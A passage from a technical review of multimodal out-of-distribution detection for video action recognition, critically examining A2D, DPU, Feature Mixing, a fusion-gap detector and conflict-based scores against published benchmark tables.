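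One loss acts on features and the other on the probabilities of wrong classes, so they are not strict opposites. Their similar results under Energy may come from something they share, such as tighter or better separated classes. A direct test would reverse the sign of the A2D loss, so that the heads also agree on the wrong classes. If detection still improved, disagreement would be an unlikely explanation.

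Work by Doorenbos and colleagues also suggests that disagreement training is not always necessary. They trained encoders for 50 epochs before adding single-modality heads, so no loss could push the heads apart during that time. Their detector worked about as well on these networks as on networks trained with DPU, a successor to A2D that also pushes the heads apart. Its FPR95 was 34.2% on HMDB51 and 6.7% on UCF101, averaged over three runs, compared with 33.8% and 6.5% for the DPU networks. The detector combines several signals, so A2D may still matter when the score is Energy.

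The MultiOOD experiments give good evidence that A2D training improves standard detectors on these benchmarks, whatever the mechanism. They do not test whether a large distance between the trained heads identifies an unknown clip. A2D could make unknown clips harder to identify this way, because it also increases disagreement on known clips, and a detector would have to distinguish that from the disagreement caused by unfamiliar actions. In the first row of the example at the start of this section, both heads give "draw sword" 70%, yet the L1 distance between their full predictions is 0.6. The distance would be 0 if they divided the remaining 30% identically.

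## Later training methods: DPU and Feature Mixing

A2D pushes the predictions of the single-modality heads apart with equal strength on every training clip. Li et al. argue that this is a mistake because clips of the same class vary. Their method, Dynamic Prototype Updating (DPU, CVPR 2025), adjusts that strength for each clip. Feature Mixing (Liu et al., NeurIPS 2025) replaces NP-Mix with a faster way of making artificial unknown clips, and the loss printed in the paper has no disagreement term.

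### Why typical clips might need less pressure

Some clips of "draw sword" show the arm and blade in full view, while others show only part of the movement. The video and flow heads usually agree on the typical clips. Li and colleagues argue that forcing the heads' predictions apart on these clips disrupts this agreement and confuses the model. DPU therefore pushes the predictions apart less for clips near the centre of their class and more for clips far from it.

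The evidence for this harm is weak. Li and colleagues cite a decline in accuracy on known classes in the Far-OOD test with HMDB51 as ID, which they call significant. With most detectors, accuracy there fell from 87.23% to 86.89% after training with A2D and NP-Mix. The published percentages fit a test with 877 known clips, so the decline amounts to three clips. In the other five video-and-flow tests, accuracy mostly rose slightly.

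### How DPU finds class centres and sets the push

DPU begins with a contrastive loss, which groups clips by class in feature space. For each clip in a training batch, the loss is

ℓ = −log( f₊ / (f₊ + f₋) ), with f₊ = Σ exp(cos(θ + m)/t) and f₋ = Σ exp(cos θ/t).

Here θ is the angle between the features of two clips in the same modality. The first sum covers clips of the same class and the second covers all others. The margin m is 10° and t is 0.05. Two clips of the same class that are 30° apart count as if they were 40° apart, which makes their term in f₊ about seven times smaller. Training moves them closer together to compensate. Another term penalises the variance of ℓ within each class, to keep any clip from being much harder to place than the rest.

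DPU also keeps a running centre P, or prototype, for each class and modality. If H is the average of the class's features in the current batch, the printed update is

P ← βP + (1 − β) r (H − P), with r = 1/(γ + VN).

N is the number of clips of that class in the batch, and V is the variance of their contrastive losses. When these losses vary a lot, r is small, so a batch with unusual clips has less influence on the centre. The paper sets β to 0.8 and γ to 0.000001.

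The formula probably contains an error. For a single feature with a centre of 2, a batch average of 3 and r = 0.5, the update gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.7, so the centre moves away from the batch average. If the first term were P instead of βP, the result would be 2.1, and the centre would move towards the batch average, as a running average should. The rate r can also become unreasonably large. A class with only one clip in the batch has zero variance, which makes r one million. In random batches of 64 clips from the 129 known Kinetics-600 classes, about three quarters of the classes present would have only one clip. The code presumably handles these cases in a way the formula does not show.

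The centre then determines how strongly the loss rewards disagreement on each clip:

L = −μ (1 − σ(F · P)) D(p, q), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

F is the clip's video features, P is the video centre of its class, and D is the Hellinger distance between the two heads' predictions. The weight on D falls as F · P rises, from 0.88μ at −2 to 0.50μ at 0 and 0.12μ at 2. As printed, the formula compares the full predictions, whereas A2D first removes the correct class. DPU may therefore also reward the heads for giving the correct class different probabilities.

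How much the weights vary depends on the scale of the features, which the formula doesn't specify. If F and P both have length 1, the weight stays between 0.27μ and 0.73μ, so the least typical clip gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the most typical one. Without such scaling, thousands of mostly positive features could easily give a product of 20 for every clip, which would make every weight almost zero.

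DPU also makes artificial outliers in nearly the same way as NP-Mix, but it blends the centres of neighbouring classes instead of individual clips. It trains the heads to be uncertain about these outliers and to disagree on them.

DPU could increase false alarms for anyone who uses disagreement itself as a warning. It pushes the heads apart hardest on unusual clips of known actions, where they probably already disagree most. Li and colleagues avoid this problem because they score clips with standard detectors.

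### DPU's results and the "up to 80%" improvement

In the Near-OOD tests with video and flow, DPU improves modestly on A2D with NP-Mix. The table gives results for the energy score.

| Near-OOD dataset | FPR95, A2D and NP-Mix | FPR95, DPU | Accuracy, A2D and NP-Mix | Accuracy, DPU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HMDB51 25/26 | 36.38% | 35.07% | 89.98% | 92.16% |
| UCF101 50/51 | 6.50% | 7.48% | 99.71% | 99.81% |
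| EPIC-Kitchens 4/4 | 67.91% | 63.62% | 71.64% | 72.39% |
| Kinetics-600 129/100 | 63.69% | 62.56% | 80.52% | 81.07% |

Li and colleagues tested nine detectors on each of four datasets. Compared with A2D and NP-Mix, DPU lowered FPR95 in 28 of the 36 pairings of detector and dataset and raised it in eight. Under DPU, two of the detectors, ASH and ReAct, have identical FPR95, AUROC and accuracy to two decimal places on all four datasets. They alter activations in different ways, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

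The abstract reports improvements of "up to 80%" in Far-OOD detection without naming the test. This must be a relative reduction in FPR95, because no Far-OOD baseline in the paper is above 73%, so a drop of 80 percentage points is impossible. The table shows four of the largest reductions:

| Known and unknown data | Detector | Ordinary training | A2D and NP-Mix | DPU | Reduction from ordinary training |
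|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HMDB51, Kinetics-600 | GEN | 41.51% | 25.66% | 7.18% | 34 points, or 83% |
| HMDB51, Kinetics-600 | kNN | 22.69% | 15.05% | 3.08% | 20 points, or 86% |
| HMDB51, Kinetics-600 | ViM | 13.68% | 9.24% | 0.01% | 14 points, or over 99% |
| Kinetics-600, UCF101 | ViM | 70.72% | 66.31% | 16.86% | 54 points, or 76% |

Li and colleagues describe the last row as a 76.16% reduction, which confirms that they calculate relative changes. The FPR95 reduction closest to 80% is kNN's in the second row, compared with A2D and NP-Mix, although ViM in the third row improved by more.

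DPU's gains are usually smaller than this. With Kinetics-600 as ID and ViM as the detector, DPU lowered FPR95 by 49 points on UCF101 compared with A2D and NP-Mix, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three unknown datasets. With the energy score instead of ViM, FPR95 on UCF101 was still 45.53%. When Doorenbos and colleagues retrained DPU, their best detector that combines features with classifier outputs had an average FPR95 of 59.2% on this test.

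Pretraining may explain some of the HMDB51 results. Li and colleagues write that their encoders started from weights trained on Kinetics-600, although the paper they cite describes the 400-class version. If they did use Kinetics-600, the encoders had already been trained on labelled examples of the "unknown" classes in the first three rows.

The FPR95 of 0.01% also does not fit the size of the test. With HMDB51 as ID, Dong and colleagues' FPR95 values match multiples of 1/877 to within about a hundredth of a point, so the lowest value above zero should be 0.11%. The same denominator fits the results for all four unknown datasets, which differ greatly in size, and the accuracies on known clips. Unless the evaluation cut every unknown dataset to the same number of clips, MultiOOD's code probably reverses the paper's definition of FPR95 and computes the share of known clips flagged as unknown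 when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones. The Near-OOD values follow the same pattern, with 459 known clips on HMDB51 and 536 on EPIC-Kitchens. If so, the percentages measure false alarms rather than missed unknown clips, though methods scored with the same code remain comparable.

### Does the adjustable push cause DPU's gains?

Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the adjustable weight with fixed ones. The table shows FPR95 with the Mahalanobis detector.

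| Weight on disagreement | UCF101 50/51 | Kinetics-600 129/100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 10.19% | 92.49% |
| 0.3 | 6.89% | 93.43% |
| 0.5 | 7.86% | 93.59% |
| 0.7 | 8.25% | 92.68% |
| DPU | 6.60% | 89.27% |

DPU does best on both datasets, but it beats a fixed weight of 0.3 on UCF101 by only about three clips. The comparison also seems to change more than the weight, because the fixed-weight networks appear to be A2D networks without DPU's contrastive loss. Their results with a weight of 0.5 on UCF101 and 0.1 on Kinetics-600 are identical to the published results for A2D with NP-Mix, including AUROC and accuracy. Dong and colleagues' released commands also use those weights on these datasets.

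That loss could explain much of the improvement. Li and colleagues also found that their contrastive training outperformed both a standard contrastive loss and plain MSP on UCF101 and Kinetics-600. On HMDB51, Dong and colleagues had found that a contrastive loss did almost as well as A2D with the energy score. A fair test of the adjustable push would change only the weight and keep the contrastive loss and the outliers the same.

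Li and colleagues also leave unclear which parts of the network DPU trains. They state that they froze all the encoder weights, but their formulas apply the contrastive loss to the encoders' output. That loss would have no effect if the encoders were fully frozen, so some later layers were presumably trainable.

### Feature Mixing swaps values between modalities

Feature Mixing makes an artificial outlier from a single known clip. It picks N random positions in the video features and N in the flow features, then swaps the values at those positions. Suppose each modality has four features and N is 2:

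| | Video features | Flow features |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip | 5, 1, 4, 0 | 2, 8, 3, 6 |
| After the swap | 8, 1, 6, 0 | 2, 5, 3, 4 |

In this example, the method picks positions 1 and 3 in the video list and positions 2 and 4 in the flow list. It swaps the 5 with the 8 and the 4 with the 6. Joining the two new lists end to end gives the outlier. With three modalities, video values move to audio, audio values to flow, and flow values to video.

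Training then minimises

L = L_cls + γ₁ L_ent,

where L_cls is the cross-entropy on known clips and L_ent is the negative entropy of the prediction for the outlier. The network therefore learns to spread its probability across the classes when it receives mixed features. The paper's diagram and equations apply this to the prediction from the joined features, which is also the prediction that the detector scores. NP-Mix trains only the single-modality heads on its mixtures, so Feature Mixing may affect the detector more directly.

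A prediction can have high entropy and still get a high energy-based score. With three classes, logits of 0, 0 and 0 give the highest possible entropy and a score of 1.10. Logits of 8, 8 and 8 give the same entropy but a score of 9.10, which is higher than the 9.00 for a confident prediction with logits of 9, 0 and 0. The improvement under Energy therefore depends on how large the network's logits are when it learns to be uncertain.

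### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem is that the outliers lie in low-likelihood regions of the distribution of known features. The proof assumes that the known features are normally distributed and uses the squared Mahalanobis distance from their average. With d features per modality, this distance averages 2d for known clips and, according to the proof, is larger for the outliers.

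Part of the increase comes from shifting the averages, since swapping N of d features moves each modality's average a fraction N/d of the way towards the other's. The rest comes from mismatched variances. If one feature has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 4, together they normally contribute 2 to the average squared distance. After they swap places, they contribute 4/1 + 1/4 = 4.25.

The variance argument makes the strong assumption that the features are uncorrelated, so it doesn't cover the correlated features that real networks usually have. The stated justification is that rotating the coordinates can remove the correlations, but exchanging two of the original features is then no longer a simple swap. A larger average distance also doesn't place every outlier in an unlikely region.

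The second theorem limits how far an outlier can be from the clip it came from:

‖F′ − F‖₂ ≤ √(2N) δ.

F and F′ are the joined features before and after the swap, and δ is the largest difference between any video feature and any flow feature of that clip. In the example, δ is 8, so the limit is √4 × 8 = 16, while the actual distance is √26, or about 5.1. The limit is larger than even the Euclidean length of F, about 12.4, so it only weakly guarantees that the outlier stays close. Liu et al. argue that the distance remains small because N is much smaller than d, but in their action-recognition experiments N is 512 and the joined list has 4,352 features, so the swap replaces nearly a quarter of them.

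Neither theorem involves real unknown clips, so only tests on such clips can show whether the training is useful. If someone swings a sword in a way that resembles "draw sword", the clip's features may lie among those of known clips, far from any artificial outlier. Real clips also never have flow values in video positions, so the network could learn to be uncertain whenever it finds such misplaced values, without learning anything about unfamiliar actions.

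### Results and speed

Liu et al. compared Feature Mixing with other outlier methods in the two Far-OOD settings, using video and optical flow as inputs and the energy score for detection. The table shows FPR95 and AUROC, averaged over four unknown datasets.

| Outlier method | HMDB51 as ID | Kinetics-600 as ID |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (ordinary training) | 29.73 / 92.60 | 61.98 / 75.07 |
| Mixup | 24.67 / 93.96 | 57.73 / 76.11 |
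| VOS | 29.36 / 93.25 | 56.94 / 77.63 |
| NPOS | 24.91 / 93.52 | 56.26 / 78.04 |
| NP-Mix | 22.72 / 93.89 | 55.31 / 79.09 |
| Feature Mixing | 20.01 / 94.17 | 54.75 / 79.23 |

Feature Mixing has the best averages, but its lead over NP-Mix on Kinetics-600 is only about half a point. With HMDB51 as ID and EPIC-Kitchens as OOD, its FPR95 was 10.15%, worse than both NP-Mix (6.96%) and ordinary training (8.10%).

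On the EPIC-Kitchens Near-OOD split with all three modalities, Feature Mixing reduced FPR95 from 69.22% to 61.38%, while NP-Mix reduced it to 62.69%. Accuracy on known actions rose from 73.13% to 73.69% with Feature Mixing but fell to 71.46% with NP-Mix.

Feature Mixing has a clearer advantage in speed. It made 2,048 outliers in 0.058 seconds. NP-Mix took 0.545 seconds, about nine times as long (the paper rounds this to ten), and VOS took 152 seconds. These times exclude the rest of training. With the batches of 16 clips that Liu et al. use, Feature Mixing would save about 4 milliseconds per batch over NP-Mix, assuming that time scales with the number of outliers and each clip yields one. That is probably little compared with the time needed to process the videos. Speed matters more for labelling every point in a driving scene, where the paper reports a 370-fold gain.

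### Is entropy training enough on its own?

The printed loss suggests that Feature Mixing achieved these results without A2D. If so, networks do not need disagreement training to match A2D with NP-Mix. But Liu et al. write that they adopted the MultiOOD framework and replaced its outlier generator, which implies that they kept A2D. Doorenbos and colleagues read it the same way, stating that all earlier multimodal methods rely on A2D.

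The "NP-Mix" baseline in Liu et al.'s main comparisons certainly included A2D, since its results are identical to Dong et al.'s results for A2D and NP-Mix together. Feature Mixing probably used A2D too, but Liu et al. never say so. It is equally unclear whether the heads also had to disagree on the mixed features, as they do with NP-Mix.

An experiment with video alone gives better evidence that entropy training can help without disagreement between modalities. Liu et al. split the video features into two halves and swapped values between them. On HMDB51 25/26, FPR95 fell from 64.05% to 57.30%, and AUROC rose from 83.14% to 84.41%. The 6.75-point drop in FPR95 is almost as large as the 6.98-point drop from A2D and NP-Mix with video and flow, although the video-only network started with a much higher FPR95.

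However, entropy training cannot explain all the gains from A2D, because A2D also improved detection on HMDB51 without any outliers. To separate the effects of A2D and entropy training, researchers would need to train the same network with and without each. Liu et al. tested A2D and Feature Mixing separately and together, but only on driving scenes.

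## Testing disagreement directly as a detector

Dong and colleagues train the single-modality heads to differ but never score a clip by the distance between them. *M3OOD* likewise defines multimodal OOD detection as scoring the combined features of all modalities. Doorenbos and colleagues tested the distance between the single-modality heads and found it a weak signal. They then built a detector that instead compares the fused head with the single-modality heads.

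### Plain disagreement is a weak score

Doorenbos and colleagues tested two measures of disagreement. The first is the distance between the full class probabilities of the video and flow heads. The second is the distance after removing the predicted class from both sets of probabilities. This follows the A2D loss, except that the loss removes the correct class, which is unknown for a test clip. In both, a large distance marks a clip as unfamiliar.

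Deleting the predicted class can remove much of the evidence that the heads disagree. Suppose the video head gives "draw sword", "dribble" and "pour" probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, and the flow head gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The L1 distance is 1.40. If the network predicts "draw sword", deleting that class halves the distance to 0.70.

Both versions were weak indicators, even on networks trained with A2D. The score that Doorenbos and colleagues propose had a lower FPR95 than plain disagreement, by 9.9 points on the Kinetics-600 Near-OOD split and by 16.0 points with Kinetics-600 as ID and HMDB51 as OOD. In a separate experiment on the Near-OOD split, their score alone had an FPR95 of 64.1%, so plain disagreement would have been at about 74%. The energy score had an FPR95 of 68.75% on the same split, even after ordinary training, so using the distance between the heads was probably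 worse than ignoring the heads.

Both tests use Kinetics-600 as the known dataset, which is a hard case for disagreement. The fused head mislabels between a fifth and a quarter of the known clips, and the single-modality heads probably make more mistakes, so they will often differ on familiar actions. Disagreement may work better on UCF101, where the fused head labels over 99% of known clips correctly. The comparison doesn't cover UCF101 or HMDB51 as known data, although the average distances that Dong and colleagues published come from HMDB51.

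### Comparing the fused head with its parts

On known clips, the fused head's logits are close to a weighted sum of the single-modality logits. The alternative, used by Doorenbos and colleagues, is to check whether this also holds for a new clip.

1. Run known clips from a validation set through the network and record the logits of every head.
2. For each class c, fit the weights that best predict the fused logit from the video and flow logits of that class: z_c(fused) ≈ w₀ + w₁ z_c(video) + w₂ z_c(flow).
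3. For a new clip, use these weights to calculate the expected fused logits, and apply softmax to get expected probabilities.
4. Measure the Euclidean distance between the expected probabilities and those the fused head actually gives.

This distance, called the fusion gap here, is the score, and a large gap marks a clip as unfamiliar. Fitting the weights requires no unknown clips, and there are only three per class, or 387 for the 129 known classes of Kinetics-600.

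The next table gives an invented example with two classes, "draw sword" and "dribble", and lists each pair of logits in that order. For both classes, the fitted rule adds half the flow logit to the video logit.

| | Known clip | Unknown clip |
|---|---:|---:|
| Video logits | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Flow logits | 6, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Expected fused logits | 4, 2 | 4.5, 1.5 |
| Actual fused logits | 4.1, 2 | 2, 2.5 |
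| L1 distance between video and flow heads | 1.46 | 0 |
| Fusion gap | 0.01 | 0.81 |

In the known clip, the video head favours "dribble" because of the gym, while the flow head gives "draw sword" a probability near 100%. Plain disagreement would flag this clip, since its distance of 1.46 is above the average for unknown clips on HMDB51. But the fusion gap is almost zero, because the fused head combines the conflicting evidence as usual. It gives "draw sword" a probability of 89%, and the rule predicts 88%.

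The video and flow heads make identical predictions for the unknown clip, so plain disagreement between them does not flag it. The rule predicts 95% for "draw sword", but the fused head gives only 38%, and this large fusion gap does flag the clip.

The details of the score have little effect on performance. Doorenbos and colleagues tried four distance functions, and FPR95 varied by at most 0.6 points. On the Kinetics-600 Near-OOD split, the full detector's FPR95 was 63.0% with separate weights for each class, 63.3% with one set of weights shared by all classes, and 63.4% with a much larger map of about 33,000 weights, in which any logit from a single modality can affect any fused logit. Fitting the rule on only 0.5% of the validation clips raised FPR95 from 63.0% to 63.3%.

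### How much of the rule comes from the architecture?

Doorenbos and colleagues report that the rule fits known data with correlations of at least 0.998 on all four datasets in the usual late-fusion network, which joins the features just before the fused head. But this design makes a high correlation likely.

Let v be the video features and f the flow features, and suppose all heads are linear, with weight vectors u, t, a and b. Leaving out constants, the video head computes u·v for a given class, the flow head computes t·f, and the fused head computes a·v + b·f, which is the sum of a video part and a flow part. The rule requires only that a point in about the same direction as u, and b in about the same direction as t. This is plausible because all the heads learn the same labels from the same features.

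Subtracting the fitted rule from the fused logit leaves

(a − w₁u)·v + (b − w₂t)·f.

The first term depends only on the video and the second only on the flow, so neither compares the two modalities. Pairing the video of a known "draw sword" clip with the flow of a known "dribble" clip would leave each term at a value typical of known clips. The difference in logits would therefore stay small, even though the video and flow show different actions.

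In a linear network, the fusion gap is thus closer to Yu and Aizawa's comparison of two heads that read the same image features. It can detect clips with unusual features, because two sets of weights that give matching outputs on known clips may give different outputs on others. But detecting unusual clips this way would not support the hypothesis that video and flow lead to different guesses on unknown actions.

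Doorenbos and colleagues also tested networks that are not linear in this way. They replaced the fused head with a transformer that lets the modalities influence each other's processing, either throughout (early fusion) or only from the halfway point on (mid-fusion).

| Fusion | HMDB51 | UCF101 | Kinetics-600 | EPIC-Kitchens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Late | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Mid | 0.971 | 0.916 | 0.934 | 0.981 |
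| Early | 0.949 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.984 |

Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the linear rule holds for all three designs. The correlations remain high, but the rule fits considerably worse. A drop in correlation from 0.998 to 0.916 raises the share of variance left unexplained (1 − r²) from 0.4% to 16%.

Correlations above 0.9 are also less impressive than they look, because any two accurate heads give the correct class a high logit. Suppose there are 25 equally common classes, and two heads each give the correct class a logit 10 higher than the others, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Their logits for any one class will have a correlation of 0.79 across clips, even though the heads have only the correct answer in common. The early- and mid-fusion figures are well above that, so some of the regularity remains without linear fusion, but the near-perfect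 0.998 is mostly a result of the architecture.

### The full detector

Doorenbos and colleagues combine the fusion gap with the fused head's logits and a distance in feature space. To compute the distance, they find directions in which the joined features of known clips hardly vary, then measure how far a new clip departs from the usual values in those directions. This distance worked better than kNN or Mahalanobis distances in their comparison.

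They turn the gap and the feature distance into the logit v of an imaginary extra class, much as ViM does. In ViM's formula, the probability of the extra class is

e^v / (e^v + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(E − v)),

where E is the energy score. A clip looks unfamiliar if v is large or the energy score is low. With v = 6, a clip with an energy score of 9.06 gets a probability of 4% for the extra class, while one with 5.06 gets 72%.

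The detector adds almost no computing time. A full test with HMDB51 as ID and Kinetics-600 as OOD took 930 seconds, compared with 920 to 947 seconds for three standard detectors.

The table compares it with the best competing method in each group of tests with video and flow. All figures are FPR95 averaged over four datasets and three training runs.

| Test | Best rival | Rival's FPR95 | Doorenbos detector |
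|---|---|---:|---:|
| Far-OOD, Kinetics-600 as ID | DPU with GEN | 45.9% | 39.7% |
| Far-OOD, HMDB51 as ID | DPU with ViM | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Near-OOD | A2D and NP-Mix with GEN or MSP | 44.4% | 43.1% |

In the two Far-OOD tests, the rival uses the same DPU-trained networks, so the improvement must come from the score. The comparison also favors the rivals, because Doorenbos and colleagues selected for each one whichever standard detector did best in that experiment, while their own detector kept the same settings throughout.

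Only the first lead is large. With HMDB51 as ID, both methods average 97.0% AUROC, and the new detector has a worse FPR95 on HAC (8.2% compared with 6.8%). In the Near-OOD tests, it leads by 0.5 to 1.1 points on HMDB51, UCF101 and EPIC-Kitchens but trails by 1.8 points on Kinetics-600.

### What the fusion gap adds

In the most informative experiment, Doorenbos and colleagues removed the detector's components one at a time. They used Kinetics-600 as the known data and tested once on the Near-OOD split and once with HAC as the unknown data. "Fused logits" without either of the other components means the energy score.

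| Components used | FPR95, Near-OOD | FPR95, HAC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fusion gap | 64.1% | 57.1% |
| Feature distance | 71.6% | 52.7% |
| Fused logits | 64.8% | 46.8% |
| Fusion gap, feature distance | 68.4% | 45.9% |
| Fusion gap, fused logits | 64.6% | 47.5% |
| Feature distance, fused logits | 64.8% | 41.7% |
| All three | 64.0% | 41.6% |

For the fusion gap, the last two rows hardly support Doorenbos and colleagues' conclusion that every component is important. Leaving the gap out of the full detector raises FPR95 by 0.8 points on the Near-OOD split and 0.1 points on HAC. The 0.8-point increase is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.1 points that they report for the full detector on that split. On HAC, adding the gap to the fused logits alone makes detection slightly worse.

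The gap does seem to contain information about unfamiliar clips, though the fused logits seem to provide most of it already. By itself, the gap does as well as the full detector on the Near-OOD split, and it lowers the feature distance's FPR95 on HAC by almost 7 points.

The softmax step may explain this overlap. Suppose that in a two-class problem the expected and actual fused logits differ by the same amount on two clips. On the first clip, the expected lead of one class over the other is 8 and the actual lead is 7. Both leads give probabilities above 99.9%, so the fusion gap is only 0.0008. On the second clip, the leads are 1 and 0, the probabilities are 73% and 50%, and the gap is 0.33. The same difference in logits thus produces a gap 400 times as large when the fused head is unsure. For this reason alone, the fusion gap will tend to be large on low-confidence clips, which detectors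 such as MSP and Energy already flag.

Doorenbos and colleagues compared distances between logits with distances between probabilities and found that the probabilities worked better. They explain that known clips have larger logits, which distorts the distances between them. Another possible reason is that probabilities bring confidence into the score. Comparing the fusion gaps of known and unknown clips on which the fused head is equally confident would show how much the gap contributes beyond confidence.

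HAC may also be a poor dataset for measuring how much the fusion gap contributes. In the early-fusion networks with Kinetics-600 as ID, the full detector's lead over the best DPU result was 14.8 points on UCF101 (40.0% compared with 54.8%), 5.1 on HMDB51, 2.7 on EPIC-Kitchens and only 1.4 on HAC. The lead was also concentrated on UCF101 in the mid-fusion networks, where it was 16.9 points. Removing the fusion gap in the UCF101 test would be much more informative, because most of the improvement occurs there.

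On the early-fusion networks, Doorenbos and colleagues compared the three ways of fitting the rule but did not report the effect of removing the gap. All three gave an FPR95 of 59.9% and an AUROC of 79.0% on the Near-OOD split. The large map can represent much more complicated relationships than the shared weights, so we would expect their results to differ if the detector depended heavily on the gap. The full detector works on networks with non-linear fusion, but this is not evidence that the fusion gap itself works on them.

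### Adding audio

Doorenbos and colleagues also ran their detector on video, flow and audio together, treating four EPIC-Kitchens actions as in-distribution. They trained the networks with A2D because the published DPU code does not support three modalities. The table shows AUROC, averaged over three runs.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD (Kinetics-600) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A2D, detector based on classifier output | 73.3% | 78.8% |
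| A2D, detector based on features | 65.8% | 87.5% |
| A2D, detector based on both | 52.0% | 98.0% |
| Doorenbos detector | 65.5% | 98.0% |

The Doorenbos detector has the best average over the two tests, but it loses by almost 8 points when the unknown actions come from the same kitchen. The feature distance is the most likely cause. Features help greatly when the filming conditions change, but they had already failed on EPIC-Kitchens with audio in the MultiOOD experiments. The detector based on both features and classifier output is barely above chance in the same test. The fusion gap might still work well there, but the published results don't include a score for it alone with three modalities.

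### Disagreement as one term in a larger score

Doorenbos and colleagues call their method the first modality-aware OOD detector for multimodal action recognition. That claim depends on what counts as a modality, because *Navigating Open Set Scenarios for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* had already proposed an ensemble that uses distances across skeleton joints, bones and velocities to reject unknown actions. These three inputs all describe the same moving skeleton, which is a reason not to count them as separate modalities, but optical flow and video also come from the same frames.

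Better evidence for a disagreement term comes from separate sensors. Im, Lim and Kim (2026), in *MAND*, detect new activities with a wearable camera, a gyroscope and an accelerometer. Their dataset has 32 activities, and the network learns 8, 4 or 2 new ones at a time. After each step, it has to recognise the activities learned so far and reject the others. The score for a clip, which is higher for familiar activities, is

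largest logit − 3P − 4D.

The logits are those of the fused head plus a weighted sum of the single-modality logits. A modality gets more weight if its logits are close to those of stored examples. P measures how far the single-modality logits are from these examples, beyond the usual spread. D measures disagreement among all four heads, including the fused one. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each head's prediction from their mean prediction.

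D is mathematically the same measure that Xia and Bouganis used for ensembles, so it too is small when every head spreads its probability almost evenly across the activities. If two heads assign all their probability to one activity and the other two assign all theirs to another, D is log 2, or 0.69, and the penalty lowers the score by 2.8.

Im and colleagues removed the parts of the score in turn. The figures are FPR95, averaged over five runs.

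| Score | 8 activities per step | 4 per step | 2 per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fused head only | 53.10% | 54.67% | 62.19% |
| Combined logits, no penalties | 51.00% | 50.27% | 58.47% |
| With distance penalty P | 48.82% | 49.96% | 57.06% |
| With disagreement penalty D | 47.37% | 47.88% | 56.53% |
| With both | 44.93% | 47.62% | 55.31% |

Removing the disagreement penalty from the complete score raises FPR95 by 3.9, 2.3 and 1.8 points, but changes AUROC by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The penalty contributes more than the fusion gap does in the Doorenbos detector, and D lowers FPR95 more than P does when either is used alone. The complete score's FPR95 has a standard deviation of 2.8 to 4.3 points across runs, so the direction of the penalty's effect on FPR95 is more reliable than its size.

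Im and colleagues argue that disagreement helps detect new activities that are close to known ones in every modality but resemble a different known activity in each. Distance to stored examples is least useful in this case. Their heads were not trained to disagree, and motion sensors, unlike optical flow, do not depend on the camera. Either difference could explain why the disagreement term, D, works better here, as could its use as a correction to a score that already includes confidence. But D also compares the fused head with the others, so the gain doesn't come purely from disagreement between sensors.

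Classifiers may disagree on new classes even when they all use the same modality. *Class Similarity-Based Multimodal Classification under Heterogeneous Category Sets* (2025) trained four classifiers with different architectures within each modality and found that their predictions matched less often on unseen classes. However, the published plots show only 30 random samples. They also compare seen classes in video with unseen classes in audio, so the lower agreement could come from the audio rather than the unfamiliar classes.

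### Scores that measure conflict

Methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence, include a measure of conflict. In *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026), it is

c = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ,

or one minus the probability that the two modalities agree. If one modality gives two classes 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, the conflict is 1 − (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.82. The fused prediction is then 50% for each class. An ordinary confidence score would already flag this case, so a separate conflict score would add little to it.

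By this formula, two heads that both assign 50% to each of two classes have a conflict of 0.5, although their predictions are identical. Other versions avoid this by reserving part of each modality's belief for "don't know" and counting only the belief that supports incompatible classes. Conflict is then high only if both modalities' predictions are confident.

That condition can make the measure almost useless. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) measured conflict between colour and infrared cameras looking for drones. When both cameras detected something, conflict never exceeded 0.00000012. In another 16% to 22% of frames, only one camera detected something. Despite this apparent disagreement, the measured conflict was exactly 0, because the method treats a missing detection as no evidence rather than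 as evidence against a drone.

*Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) found the same dependence on confidence after mismatching the modalities of its test examples. Conflict clearly distinguished the mismatched examples on the Caltech dataset, where each modality was confident on its own. It stayed low on Scene15 because every modality was already uncertain, and on the bird dataset CUB because one of the two was.

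## Whether results repeat across runs, datasets and detectors

Training the same network twice gives different results, because a random seed sets the starting weights of its new heads and the order of the training clips. Many of the differences between A2D, DPU and the Doorenbos detector are only a few points of FPR95, so a single run of each cannot show which is better. The results also depend on which actions are unknown and which formula scores the clips.

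### The original repeats covered one dataset

Dong and colleagues repeated their comparison with three seeds and, separately, with five random divisions of the classes into known and unknown. A2D with NP-Mix did better on average than ordinary training in both checks. They call the improvement significant, but they plot the individual results instead of reporting a statistical test. Both checks cover only the HMDB51 Near-OOD benchmark.

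The division of classes into known and unknown probably matters most on EPIC-Kitchens. MultiOOD uses a subset of this dataset with eight actions, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them as known. In 40 of these, either "put" or "take" is known and the other is unknown, so the detector has to tell two very similar actions apart. Its results for this dataset come from only one of the 70 divisions.

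### A second group retrained A2D and DPU

Doorenbos and colleagues, at the University of Bonn, retrained DPU and A2D with three seeds, using the released code and settings. They retrained DPU for all the video-and-flow tests. They retrained A2D, always with NP-Mix, for the Near-OOD tests and for Far-OOD with HMDB51 as ID, but copied its published results for Far-OOD with Kinetics-600 as ID.

They conclude that their numbers are very similar to the published ones, though the averages match more closely than the results of single tests. The table shows DPU's FPR95 with the GEN detector and includes standard deviations for the retrained networks.

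| Known data | Unknown data | Published | Retrained |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HMDB51 | Kinetics-600 | 7.2% | 19.3 ± 0.2% |
| HMDB51 | UCF101 | 36.4% | 27.2 ± 1.9% |
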